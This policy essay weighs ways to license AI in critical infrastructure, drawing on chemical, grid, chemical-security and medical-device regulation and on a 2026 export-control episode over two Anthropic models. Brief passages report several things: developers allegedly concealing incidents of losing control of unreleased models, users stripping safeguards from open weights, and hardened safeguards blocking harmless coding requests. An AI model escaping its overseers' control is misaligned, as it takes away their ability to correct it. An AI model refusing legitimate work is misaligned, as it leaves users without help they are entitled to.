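EPA used this power for asbestos in 2019. Companies had stopped making products such as vinyl-asbestos floor tiles, but they could still legally resume making some of them. Under the new rule, a company that wanted to make the tiles again would first have to notify EPA and get through its review.

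An AI approval rule could name a specific use, such as "changing chemical doses without an operator's confirmation at a waterworks serving more than 100,000 people". A utility might use a model for its newsletter for two years without telling anyone, then file a notice 90 days before connecting it to the dosing controls. A travel agent would never need to read the rule. This answers the objection about general-purpose models better than a label such as "high-risk model" does, because permission depends on the new use rather than on everything the model might do.

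The analogy is weaker for existing uses. EPA doesn't treat a use as new if companies are already engaged in it when the agency proposes the rule. Utilities that had connected their models by then would escape approval, and others might hurry to connect theirs before the proposal. Legislators would need a separate deadline for existing installations.

Triethanolamine is also the same substance today as it was in 1990, but a developer can update a model every few weeks under the same name. The regulator would have to decide which updates made an approved use count as new. The July FRONTIER Act offers a useful starting point. It calls for a fresh risk assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, with new features and the release of weights as examples.

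Most importantly, the chemical rule assumes that a business plans the new use and has a reason to obey the law, so a significant new use rule suits waterworks much better than weapons. A factory spends months preparing a production line and can tolerate giving 90 days' notice. Someone who wants to make a weapon can turn a model's chemistry lesson into a dangerous exchange with one sentence, and will not notify anybody.

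### Models that anyone can download

The replies so far depend on someone controlling access. Developers of open-weight models give up that control, because anyone can download the weights and run a copy privately. Users can also fine-tune their copy to remove many of the safeguards.

A chemical supplier has a continuing role under the significant new use rule. It generally has to tell its customers about the restriction or file the notice itself, and it may have to stop supplying a customer who ignores the rule. Customers who use up the chemical have to buy more, but someone who downloads a model can keep using and copying it without contacting the developer again.

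A regulator could treat publishing a model's weights as the new use. S. 5616 took a similar approach by including open-source release in its definition of deployment, so the developer would have had to test the model and give notice before releasing it. Any prohibition would have to come before publication, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The test would also need to assume that users will remove the safeguards. Warner's phrase "could be modified to exhibit" would account for this, but it could cover almost every powerful open model, since people can modify all of them.

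This would heavily burden models that universities and small companies value because they can run and change them freely. Masnick (2026) describes how talk of restricting Chinese models led Nvidia to organise an open letter in July 2026 defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after publication, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic said it opposed a ban on open weights, though Masnick argues that its conditions would forbid what makes such models good.

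Open weights are much less of a problem for infrastructure. A waterworks that downloads a model still has to connect it to the pumps, and an inspector can find that connection without the developer's help. A local copy can even be easier to license, because it doesn't change until the utility installs an update.

### Models, uses or companies

The dispute over the general-purpose objection is part of a wider one about whether AI law should regulate models, uses or companies.

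*Frontier AI Regulation* and *Certified Safe* argue for regulating models themselves, partly because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It warns that the strength of a government checkpoint is limited by the agency's capacity to keep up with releases.

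Supporters of mandatory review also distrust the developers. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders in September that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. It asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. This is a good argument for examining models before release, but not for choosing a narrow licence over a general one.

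In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for attention to how models are used. The same persuasive email could market a product or help steal a password, so testing the model alone can't show whether the email is safe. Their argument is convincing for emails and for pump settings, which are right or wrong only for a particular plant. It is less convincing for detailed instructions on making a nerve agent. Few members of the public have a good reason to need them, so regulators can judge that output fairly well without knowing the context.

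Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. They argue that a computing threshold for each model can quickly become outdated, and that much of the danger depends on how a company behaves while developing and using its models. Regulators already supervise banks as institutions without approving every loan. A company-wide rule also avoids the question of which category a model fits.

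The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act adopted part of this idea. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Representative Jay Obernolte says the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". A developer counts as "large" only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company that trained a model above the computing threshold but spent only $900 million would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. The spending minimum spares smaller firms, but a cheap model can also be dangerous, as shown by the drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

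Congress could also let the states regulate how AI is used. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the July bill, says the bill would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally preserve state authority over how people deploy and use AI. A state could then license AI at its waterworks while the federal government supervised the developer. The two regulators would need to share information, because a fault the federal government found in a model could affect plants in every state that used the model.

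*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft statute that would rely less on regulators. It would require transparency about frontier systems, strengthen the common law under which injured people can sue, and create a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules. The threat of a lawsuit could make a utility and its vendor careful about a dosing assistant, because both have money to lose and a court can trace what happened. That threat would do less to deter someone who used an anonymous copy of a free model to make a weapon, and a court might struggle to determine which model had helped.

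## What happened when two AI models needed an export licence

In June 2026 the US government imposed an export licence requirement on two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered only foreign users, so in principle most Americans could have kept using the models without permission. Within hours nobody could use either model, and Fable stayed unavailable for more than two weeks. Congress did not write export law for chatbots, but the episode is a rare practical test of an AI licence meant to affect only some users.

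### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. As with their 5.1 successors, Fable was the public version and Mythos was the less restricted version, which went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Accounts differ on whether the government had agreed to the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials several times and they did not object. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying the government approved it. A formal licensing system would have produced a document showing whether the government had approved the release.

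On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials about a weakness in Fable's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early the next day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, but was given no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

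The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or making it available to a foreign national anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

After two weeks of talks, a second letter on 26 June let listed organisations use Mythos without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". The restrictions on Fable remained until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic reopened Fable to the public on 1 July, so the ordinary consumers whom a narrow licence is meant to spare waited longest for access.

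Lutnick's final letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. As Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out, the letter gave no criteria for doing so and promised Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

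### A licence requirement by private letter

Exporters can usually find out from published rules whether a product needs a licence. An "is informed" letter instead tells a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that certain transactions now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming particular buyers. The Anthropic letter named no buyers and applied to foreign people everywhere.

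Lutnick cited two authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared Fable and Mythos could reach such users.

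Lawyers soon questioned whether these powers were broad enough to support the letter. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied worldwide and covered ordinary civilians as well as spies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide requirement.

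It was also unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive only answers to their questions, and the weights stay on the provider's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model.

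Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model through its answers may not be enough to create a controlled release.

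Past practice also supports the doubters. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework at least plausible. In Rozenshtein's analysis, export law fits the model's weights best and arguably fits dangerous answers, while controlling all use of the model is the hardest to justify. Controlling only the weights would not have affected the public, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might have been needed to fix the problem.

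A customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### Why the restriction reached every user

Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up with an email address and don't state their nationality, that common software can disguise their location, and that an American can forward the model's answers to anyone.

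Anthropic needed to know each user's immigration status, which even a user's colleagues may not know. A better location check would not have been enough, because the letter covered a French engineer working in San Francisco without a green card. Export law treats lawful permanent residents like citizens, so a passport check would have wrongly blocked French engineers who had green cards.

Business accounts also make it harder to block foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that foreign employees can reach a model indirectly, through internal tools and automated agents. Suppose an Ohio software company has 40 employees, five of them on temporary work visas, and its coding tool sends everyone's requests through one account. Anthropic can identify the company but not the person typing, so it would have to trust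 the company to block those five people and any automated jobs they start. This probably explains why Anthropic also switched off Mythos, even though it knew which organisations were using it.

The threat of penalties made it risky to rely on an imperfect check for foreign users. If 100 million of them tried to use the model and the check stopped 99.9 percent, 100,000 would still get through. A company facing criminal liability has good reason to switch the model off for everyone.

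The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by basing access on a person's employer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that foreign employees of the listed organisations could use the model, as could Anthropic's own. Anthropic only needed to know which organisation an account belonged to. That would not have worked for Fable, because many people use a public chatbot outside work. Commerce brought Fable back by removing the nationality restriction altogether.

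Officials may not have expected the restriction to affect only foreigners. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export law because Anthropic could comply only by shutting it off. Their earlier requests to withdraw the model support that reading. If so, the worldwide shutdown was close to what the government wanted and is weaker evidence that a carefully planned restriction on foreign users would fail. The identification problem was real either way, since Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to keep serving Americans if it could. However, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

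### The dispute over the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had based the letter on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. The decision to require a licence can therefore get less scrutiny than a later application for one.

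Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked about this on 18 June. Their twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), included whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Kessler's explanation of how such letters normally work doesn't show whether Commerce followed the 2018 process.

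David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the action, saying that the administration had acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem. Sacks accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Albergotti, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company never refused (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, partly supported the action. He said the administration was right to treat AI hacking abilities as a security issue, but worried about cutting off the people who defend American networks (CyberScoop, *Lawmakers leery about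 Trump administration’s Anthropic order*, 2026).

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It said the order met none of those principles, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the administration to lift the controls. Anthropic's relationship with the government was already poor because the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order, but outsiders had little to check his denial against because there was no published standard.

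On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, asked the administration to share its criteria and give companies a way to contest decisions. They warned in their letter (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026) that sudden interruptions could drive customers to Chinese models, and said that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the shutdown. The rise reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers switched, but a hospital or bank would have good reason to want a second supplier.

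### GPT-5.6 and the de facto licensing argument

While both Anthropic models were still off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request to an American company before a release.

OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It presented the arrangement as voluntary and temporary, and said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a wider launch on 7 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's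 chief executive, called the talks a "collaborative back and forth".

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Public | Selected partners | Not yet released |
| 12 to 26 June | Off | Off | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | Off | Listed organisations | Selected partners |
| 1 to 8 July | Public | Selected organisations | Selected partners |
| From 9 July | Public | Selected organisations | Public |

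The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. According to the paper, the president now decides, without explicit authority from Congress, what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the Anthropic letter, stated that its review provisions did not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

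Neither case exactly fits the definition of pre-deployment approval. The Fable restriction had legal force but came three days after release. The GPT-5.6 restriction came before wide release, but it was a request, and OpenAI broke no known law by planning an open launch. Together, the two cases are harder to dismiss as examples of required approval. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Kessler told the House that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route. After watching a competitor lose its main product overnight, a developer could reasonably treat the next request as an order.

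The argument is therefore convincing about the practical effect on the strongest models in the summer of 2026. Groups with very different politics largely agreed, and the free-market R Street Institute also described the Anthropic letter as the preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed. It is less clear that a settled system exists. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or what happens if officials do nothing. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to attach conditions, including public disclosure and court review.

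### What more time or better wording could have changed

Some of the damage occurred because customers had no time to move their work to another model and Anthropic had no time to build a system for checking users. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic might have verified its business customers and kept serving them. Extra time would also have spared the public the shutdown, but everyone would have had to prove their citizenship or residence before using a chatbot.

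Other problems came from the letter's wording. It could have covered only Mythos, whose users were few and known, or exempted foreign employees of approved organisations from the start, as the second letter did. It could also have required Anthropic to strengthen Fable's safeguards by a deadline. Anthropic did strengthen them during the talks, though this also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests, so a rule could have governed the product's behaviour without requiring anyone to check who each user was.

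Any licence that allows some people and excludes others would still require identifying users. This is manageable for a waterworks, which is one customer at a known address, but much harder for a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, especially when the people the rule is meant to exclude are the most likely to lie.

Commerce chose a more workable boundary in its November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China and certain other places. A data centre that rents out thousands of chips has contracts with its large customers and can investigate who owns them without checking the nationality of every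 person who uses a model. However, shell companies can hide their owners, and the meaning of "significant" is open to dispute.

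## How approval is given, audited and enforced

The Commerce Department imposed and lifted its licence requirement for Fable in less than three weeks, so it never had to check a licensed model a year later. A permanent scheme would need such a check for every licence. Regulators have long done similar work under the grid and chemical rules, though neither set of rules licensed products. NERC sets standards for electricity companies and later checks whether they followed them. Under CFATS, the chemical rules, DHS approved a site's security plan, usually when the site was already operating.

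### How NERC checks electricity companies

The cycle begins when a company joins NERC's register. Most companies can then switch on new equipment and start work without asking NERC. But NERC's regional bodies must first certify that reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators, whose mistakes can affect a wide area, have the staff, tools and procedures for the job. This certification is the closest the grid rules come to an operating licence, and it is rare. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025) records one full certification in the first half of 2025.

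Six regional bodies do most of the checking. Each one assesses how much harm a company's failure could do and how good its internal checks are, then decides how closely to watch it. Companies in the three certified roles face an audit at least every three years, while others have no fixed interval. The regional body announces an audit about 270 days ahead and sends a formal notice 90 days ahead, so a company has ample time to put its records in order.

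Between audits, a regional body may ask a company to certify that it meets particular requirements, sometimes with evidence. It can also spot-check the company, sometimes after an accident or a complaint. A spot check covers fewer requirements than an audit. A company that finds its own breach can report it. A company with a good record may log minor breaches and submit the log periodically.

Auditors can't read everything, so they take samples. CIP-007, for example, requires companies to look for new security patches for their higher-rated systems at least every 35 days. A utility with 400 devices that kept a separate record for each would have about 12,400 records after three years. If 1 percent of them were faulty, an auditor who drew 50 at random would have about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one. If 5 percent were faulty, the chance would be about 92 percent. Sampling can therefore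 expose a company that is often careless, but it will probably miss a single dangerous lapse.

NERC therefore depends heavily on what companies tell it. It received 863 reports of possible breaches in the first half of 2025, and companies had found nearly 80 percent of them through their own checks. Those reports cover all of NERC's standards, but many involve the security standards. According to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026), five security standards accounted for more than 800 breaches that year.

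NERC takes a high share of self-reports as a sign that companies are good at catching their own mistakes. It could also mean that auditors seldom find what companies miss or hide. A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. WECC, the regional body for the western grid, says in its *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) that self-reports under the security standards rose 50 percent in four years, with notable increases in patching and physical security. WECC notes that better internal checks and new versions of the standards can both produce more reports.

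Some outside checks exist. NERC reviews a sample of the regional bodies' audits, partly to see whether someone else could reasonably have reached the same conclusions. FERC's staff also run their own security audits. In fiscal 2025 they found that most of the procedures they examined met the standards but some possible breaches remained, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*.

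The paperwork for the security standards takes about 833,000 hours and costs about $64 million a year across the industry, according to PolicyRisk's summary of a 2026 federal notice.

### Penalties and the $10 million settlement

A company that breaks a standard has to fix the problem and take steps to stop it happening again. A more serious breach may require a formal mitigation plan with deadlines. Of the repairs companies finished over the past five years, they completed about 80 percent within six months of reporting the breach.

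Fines are much less common than breaches. Less than 10 percent of the cases that NERC and its regional bodies processed in the first half of 2025 posed a moderate or serious risk. These bodies can close a minor case without a penalty once the company has dealt with the breach, though the case stays on record. This encourages companies to report small mistakes.

The maximum fine is far higher than what companies usually pay. eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* (2026) puts it at $1,584,648 per violation per day, so a week-long breach could in theory cost $11.1 million. Certrec's *Orange and Rockland Utilities, Inc. (ORU) Assessed a Penalty of $102,000* describes a recent case in which a New York utility reported inconsistent ratings of how much power equipment at 17 facilities could safely carry. The fine came to $6,000 per facility.

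The best-known security case ended in a $10 million settlement, which NERC filed with FERC in January 2019. It covered 127 violations, of which NERC rated 13 as serious risks, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal. NERC considered them more worrying as a group because many had lasted a long time and the company had repeated some failures. It attributed them partly to weak involvement by managers and poor coordination between parts of the business. The company also agreed to give senior executives a larger role and to create a central office for security compliance.

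The fine averaged about $79,000 per violation, a small sum for a large utility. The promised changes in management may have mattered more. An AI regulator could also use a settlement to require management changes, such as putting one executive in charge of every model connected to a utility's controls.

NERC withheld the company's name to avoid helping attackers, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy. In 2020 FERC and NERC stopped publishing even edited versions of security cases. They had good reason, since a list of a power company's unpatched computers would help an intruder, but the secrecy also prevents customers and researchers from judging whether the regulator is lenient. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the number of breaches, their general type and the total fines each year, while withholding the technical details.

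### How DHS approved a security plan

Once DHS had given a chemical site a final risk tier, the owner normally had 120 days to submit a security plan. The plan had to meet 18 performance standards on matters such as fences, deliveries, staff checks and computer security. DHS could not reject a plan just because it lacked a particular measure. A site could protect a tank with guards, cameras or a stronger wall, as long as the protection met the standards.

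DHS first read the plan and, if it looked adequate, issued a letter of authorisation. An inspector then visited to check whether the plan matched the site. If it did, DHS issued a letter of approval. According to testimony by NPPD (2012), the branch of DHS then in charge, DHS could ask the owner to revise an inadequate plan, and could disapprove it if the owner never produced an acceptable one. About a year after approval, another inspector visited to check whether the owner had carried out the plan.

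These later visits were necessary because an approved plan could include measures that the site had not yet put in place. GAO reported in 2015 that 34 of the first 69 sites to receive a compliance inspection had missed at least one deadline in their plans. That was a small, early group, but CISA said in 2023 that more than a third of inspections still found security gaps, a figure that Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) repeats. CISA was asking Congress to renew the programme at the time, so it had a reason to stress what inspectors found. Even so, the two figures suggest that regulators should keep checking sites after approving their plans.

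By June 2023, DHS inspectors had made 4,691 authorisation inspections and 10,785 compliance inspections. Chemical Facility Security News (2018) gives totals of 3,713 authorisation inspections and 3,684 compliance inspections for June 2018, so over the next five years DHS made about seven compliance inspections for every authorisation inspection. Each site needed approval once but had to be checked many times. Chemical Facility Security News' *OCS Publishes CFATS Update* (2023) reports that 95 percent of covered sites had an approved plan in April 2023.

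### The backlog of security plans

The approval process barely worked for its first few years. An internal DHS memo in November 2011, more than four years after the rules began, said the department had not yet approved any plans.

When GAO examined the process in 2013, about 3,120 plans were waiting for approval, and DHS expected to approve 30 to 40 a month. GAO estimated that it would take seven to nine years to clear the backlog and eight to ten to get the whole system running, including compliance inspections.

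One cause was that specialists originally reviewed the parts of a plan one after another, so a delay with the computer specialist held up everyone else. Many plans also lacked the detail reviewers needed, so DHS had to make extra visits to find out what a site was proposing. DHS later had teams review different parts at the same time. DHS considered this a big improvement, but GAO noted that DHS had kept no data on the old method and so couldn't measure the difference.

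The backlog delayed enforcement as well as approval. DHS did not inspect a site for compliance until it had approved its plan, and GAO found that these inspections had only recently begun as of February 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2015) warned that DHS would probably have to start reinspecting approved sites before it had finished the first round of approvals.

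Approvals then sped up considerably. Simultaneous reviews and growing experience probably both helped. Chemical Facility Security News (2015), discussing a new GAO report, said GAO expected DHS to clear the queue the following year.

The delay left people near the sites less protected, but the sites kept operating. If an AI licence required approval before use, a seven-year queue would instead keep useful software out of waterworks, and the regulator would soon face pressure to approve applications with little scrutiny.

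### The expedited route that few companies used

In December 2014 Congress created a faster route to approval for sites in the two lower-risk tiers. A site could adopt specific security measures from DHS guidance and certify, under penalty of perjury, that its plan complied. DHS then had 100 days to look for obvious defects, and the site could skip the authorisation inspection.

By April 2017 only two of 2,496 eligible sites had used the fast route, according to GAO. This was partly because most sites had already submitted ordinary plans and the queue was shrinking. The measures on the fast route were also stricter and less flexible. Some companies valued the authorisation inspection because it let them discuss the plan with an official before spending money on it.

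The chemical industry's experience suggests that companies may prefer a slower review to self-certification if the review gives them more freedom and a clear answer. An AI regulator would therefore be unwise to plan for a small staff on the assumption that most applicants will self-certify.

### What makes AI harder to approve

Approval of an AI model can go out of date sooner than an inspection of physical equipment such as a fence, because a vendor may replace the model twice in three months. Current grid standards already cover ordinary software changes. Under CIP-010, a company must record the approved configuration of each higher-rated system and update the record within 30 days of a change. For the highest-rated systems, it must normally test a change before making it on the real equipment. Certified companies may also need a new review after a major change, such as moving a control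 centre or replacing its main software.

Those rules depend on the company knowing that something has changed. When a utility uses a model on a developer's servers, the developer can change the model's behaviour without changing the software on the utility's own computers. A licence should therefore require the developer to keep an approved version available and to announce any change well in advance. Alternatively, the utility could run a local copy of the model.

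The same model can also perform well at one plant and badly at another. A dosing assistant trained on river water may recommend the wrong dose for water from a deep well, and one designed for readings every minute may fail where the sensors report every hour. Testing the model once in a government laboratory would not reveal these problems. A trial at each site would be better. The assistant would recommend doses for about a month while the existing system stayed in control, and engineers could compare its recommendations with the doses they used. That month might include no storms or broken sensors, so they would also need to test the assistant on records of past emergencies.

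The third difficulty is that a utility can't show an inspector how a developer trained or tested a model, whereas a chemical company could show its own locks and cameras. Medical device regulation offers a partial solution. The FDA lets a supplier send confidential technical information directly to the agency in a "master file". With the supplier's permission, a device company can rely on the file in its application without reading it. An AI developer could supply a model's shared technical record in the same way. The regulator would still need the power to question the developer when the record was incomplete.

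### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a way to avoid reviewing every update to a medical device. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

FDA guidance from December 2024 explains what a plan for changes to a device's AI software should contain. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make and describes how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, including the score each new version must reach. It also assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The device must keep its original intended use. If a manufacturer wants to make a significant change outside the plan, or if a new version fails the agreed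 tests, it can't rely on the earlier authorisation.

The FDA accepted such a plan in 2020, before the law was passed, for software that guides medical staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart. Companies and the agency have therefore shown that the method can work. Much less public evidence exists on whether devices remain as safe after several rounds of changes that the FDA did not review.

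For a dosing assistant at a waterworks, a plan might sort changes like this:

| Change | New approval? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the plant's latest readings | No | The new version must do at least as well on a fixed set of past emergencies |
| Adding a second sensor of the same type | No | One week running alongside the old version |
| Raising the maximum dose | Yes | |
| Acting without an operator's confirmation | Yes | |
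| Replacing the underlying model with a different one | Yes | |

The last row describes the main limit of change plans. The developer of a small predictive model can say fairly precisely what retraining will change, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually can't list in advance what its next generation will do differently. Change plans would therefore suit predictive models, which CISA associates with operations, better than they would suit a chatbot that a utility had connected to its pumps.

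Urgent security fixes need separate treatment. If a developer discovers that outsiders can take over its dosing assistant, it would be dangerous to make utilities wait two months for permission to install the fix. The rule could let a utility install an emergency fix at once, provided that it told the regulator within a day or so and the developer submitted its test results soon afterwards. Auditors would need to check that companies didn't describe ordinary upgrades as emergencies.

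### How many reviews a regulator would face

Even a narrow licence could create a lot of work for the regulator. If it covered 300 operators, each with five AI systems that need approval, the regulator would have 1,500 systems to approve at the start. If each system then had four significant updates a year, the regulator would have 6,000 updates to approve annually, or 500 a month.

By CISA's count, CFATS averaged about 160 inspections a month in its last years. The AI regulator would need to review updates at more than three times that rate, and in under three years its reviews would outnumber all the inspections DHS made under CFATS up to June 2023. The comparison is rough, because inspectors have to travel to chemical sites while reviewers could read many software updates at a desk. However, it takes longer to learn to recognise a bad model than a bad fence.

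Change plans would help a great deal. The table assumes that each review takes 40 hours and that each reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for reviews. It also assumes that change plans, where they exist, cover 80 percent of updates, and that the regulator audits a tenth of those updates.

| Updates per system each year | Change plans? | Reviews and audits a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
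| 4 | No | 500 | 160 |
| 4 | Yes | 140 | 45 |
| 12 | No | 1,500 | 480 |
| 12 | Yes | 420 | 134 |

With quarterly updates and change plans, the monthly total is slightly below the CFATS rate. With monthly updates, it is well above that rate even with change plans, so the definition of a "significant" update would matter as much as the number of operators. A shared technical record for each model would further reduce the work.

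The figure of 300 operators is the weakest assumption. More than 400 American water systems serve over 100,000 people each, and that count excludes power companies and chemical plants. Not all of these systems will connect AI to their controls soon, but a threshold well below 100,000 people could bring in thousands of operators.

The first approvals would be a separate burden. At 40 a month, the rate DHS hoped for in 2013, the regulator would need a little over three years to approve all 1,500 systems. Once half had licences, those systems alone would produce 250 updates a month while the rest still awaited approval. The Congressional Research Service saw the same problem in CFATS. Legislators could reduce the problem by starting with systems that act without an operator's confirmation and giving the others later deadlines.

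### The staff available now

The obvious source of reviewers is the Commerce Department's testing center, recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls it "tiny" and puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had lost staff and lacked a permanent leader in November 2026.

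The story gives no staff total, but the budget allows a rough estimate of the maximum. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people. Even if all 40 did nothing but review, they would be a quarter of the 160 reviewers needed for quarterly updates without change plans, and five short of the 45 needed with them. The center's current work is also quite different. Its publications listed by NIST, its parent institute, include evaluations of individual Chinese models and guidance on testing methods, but no inspections of waterworks or power plants.

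The center's budget could grow. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year, which would pay for about 400 people at the same cost per person. Some of them would have to be engineers who understand pumps and turbines. It may be easier to teach existing grid and water inspectors about AI and let the center examine the underlying models.

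The center's independence would be harder to secure with money. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters argue the connection could bring the center more influence and funding, while critics fear officials could change or suppress its findings to please the industry. By then the center had also stopped publishing its research, though NIST's list now includes a new draft open for public comment until February 2027.

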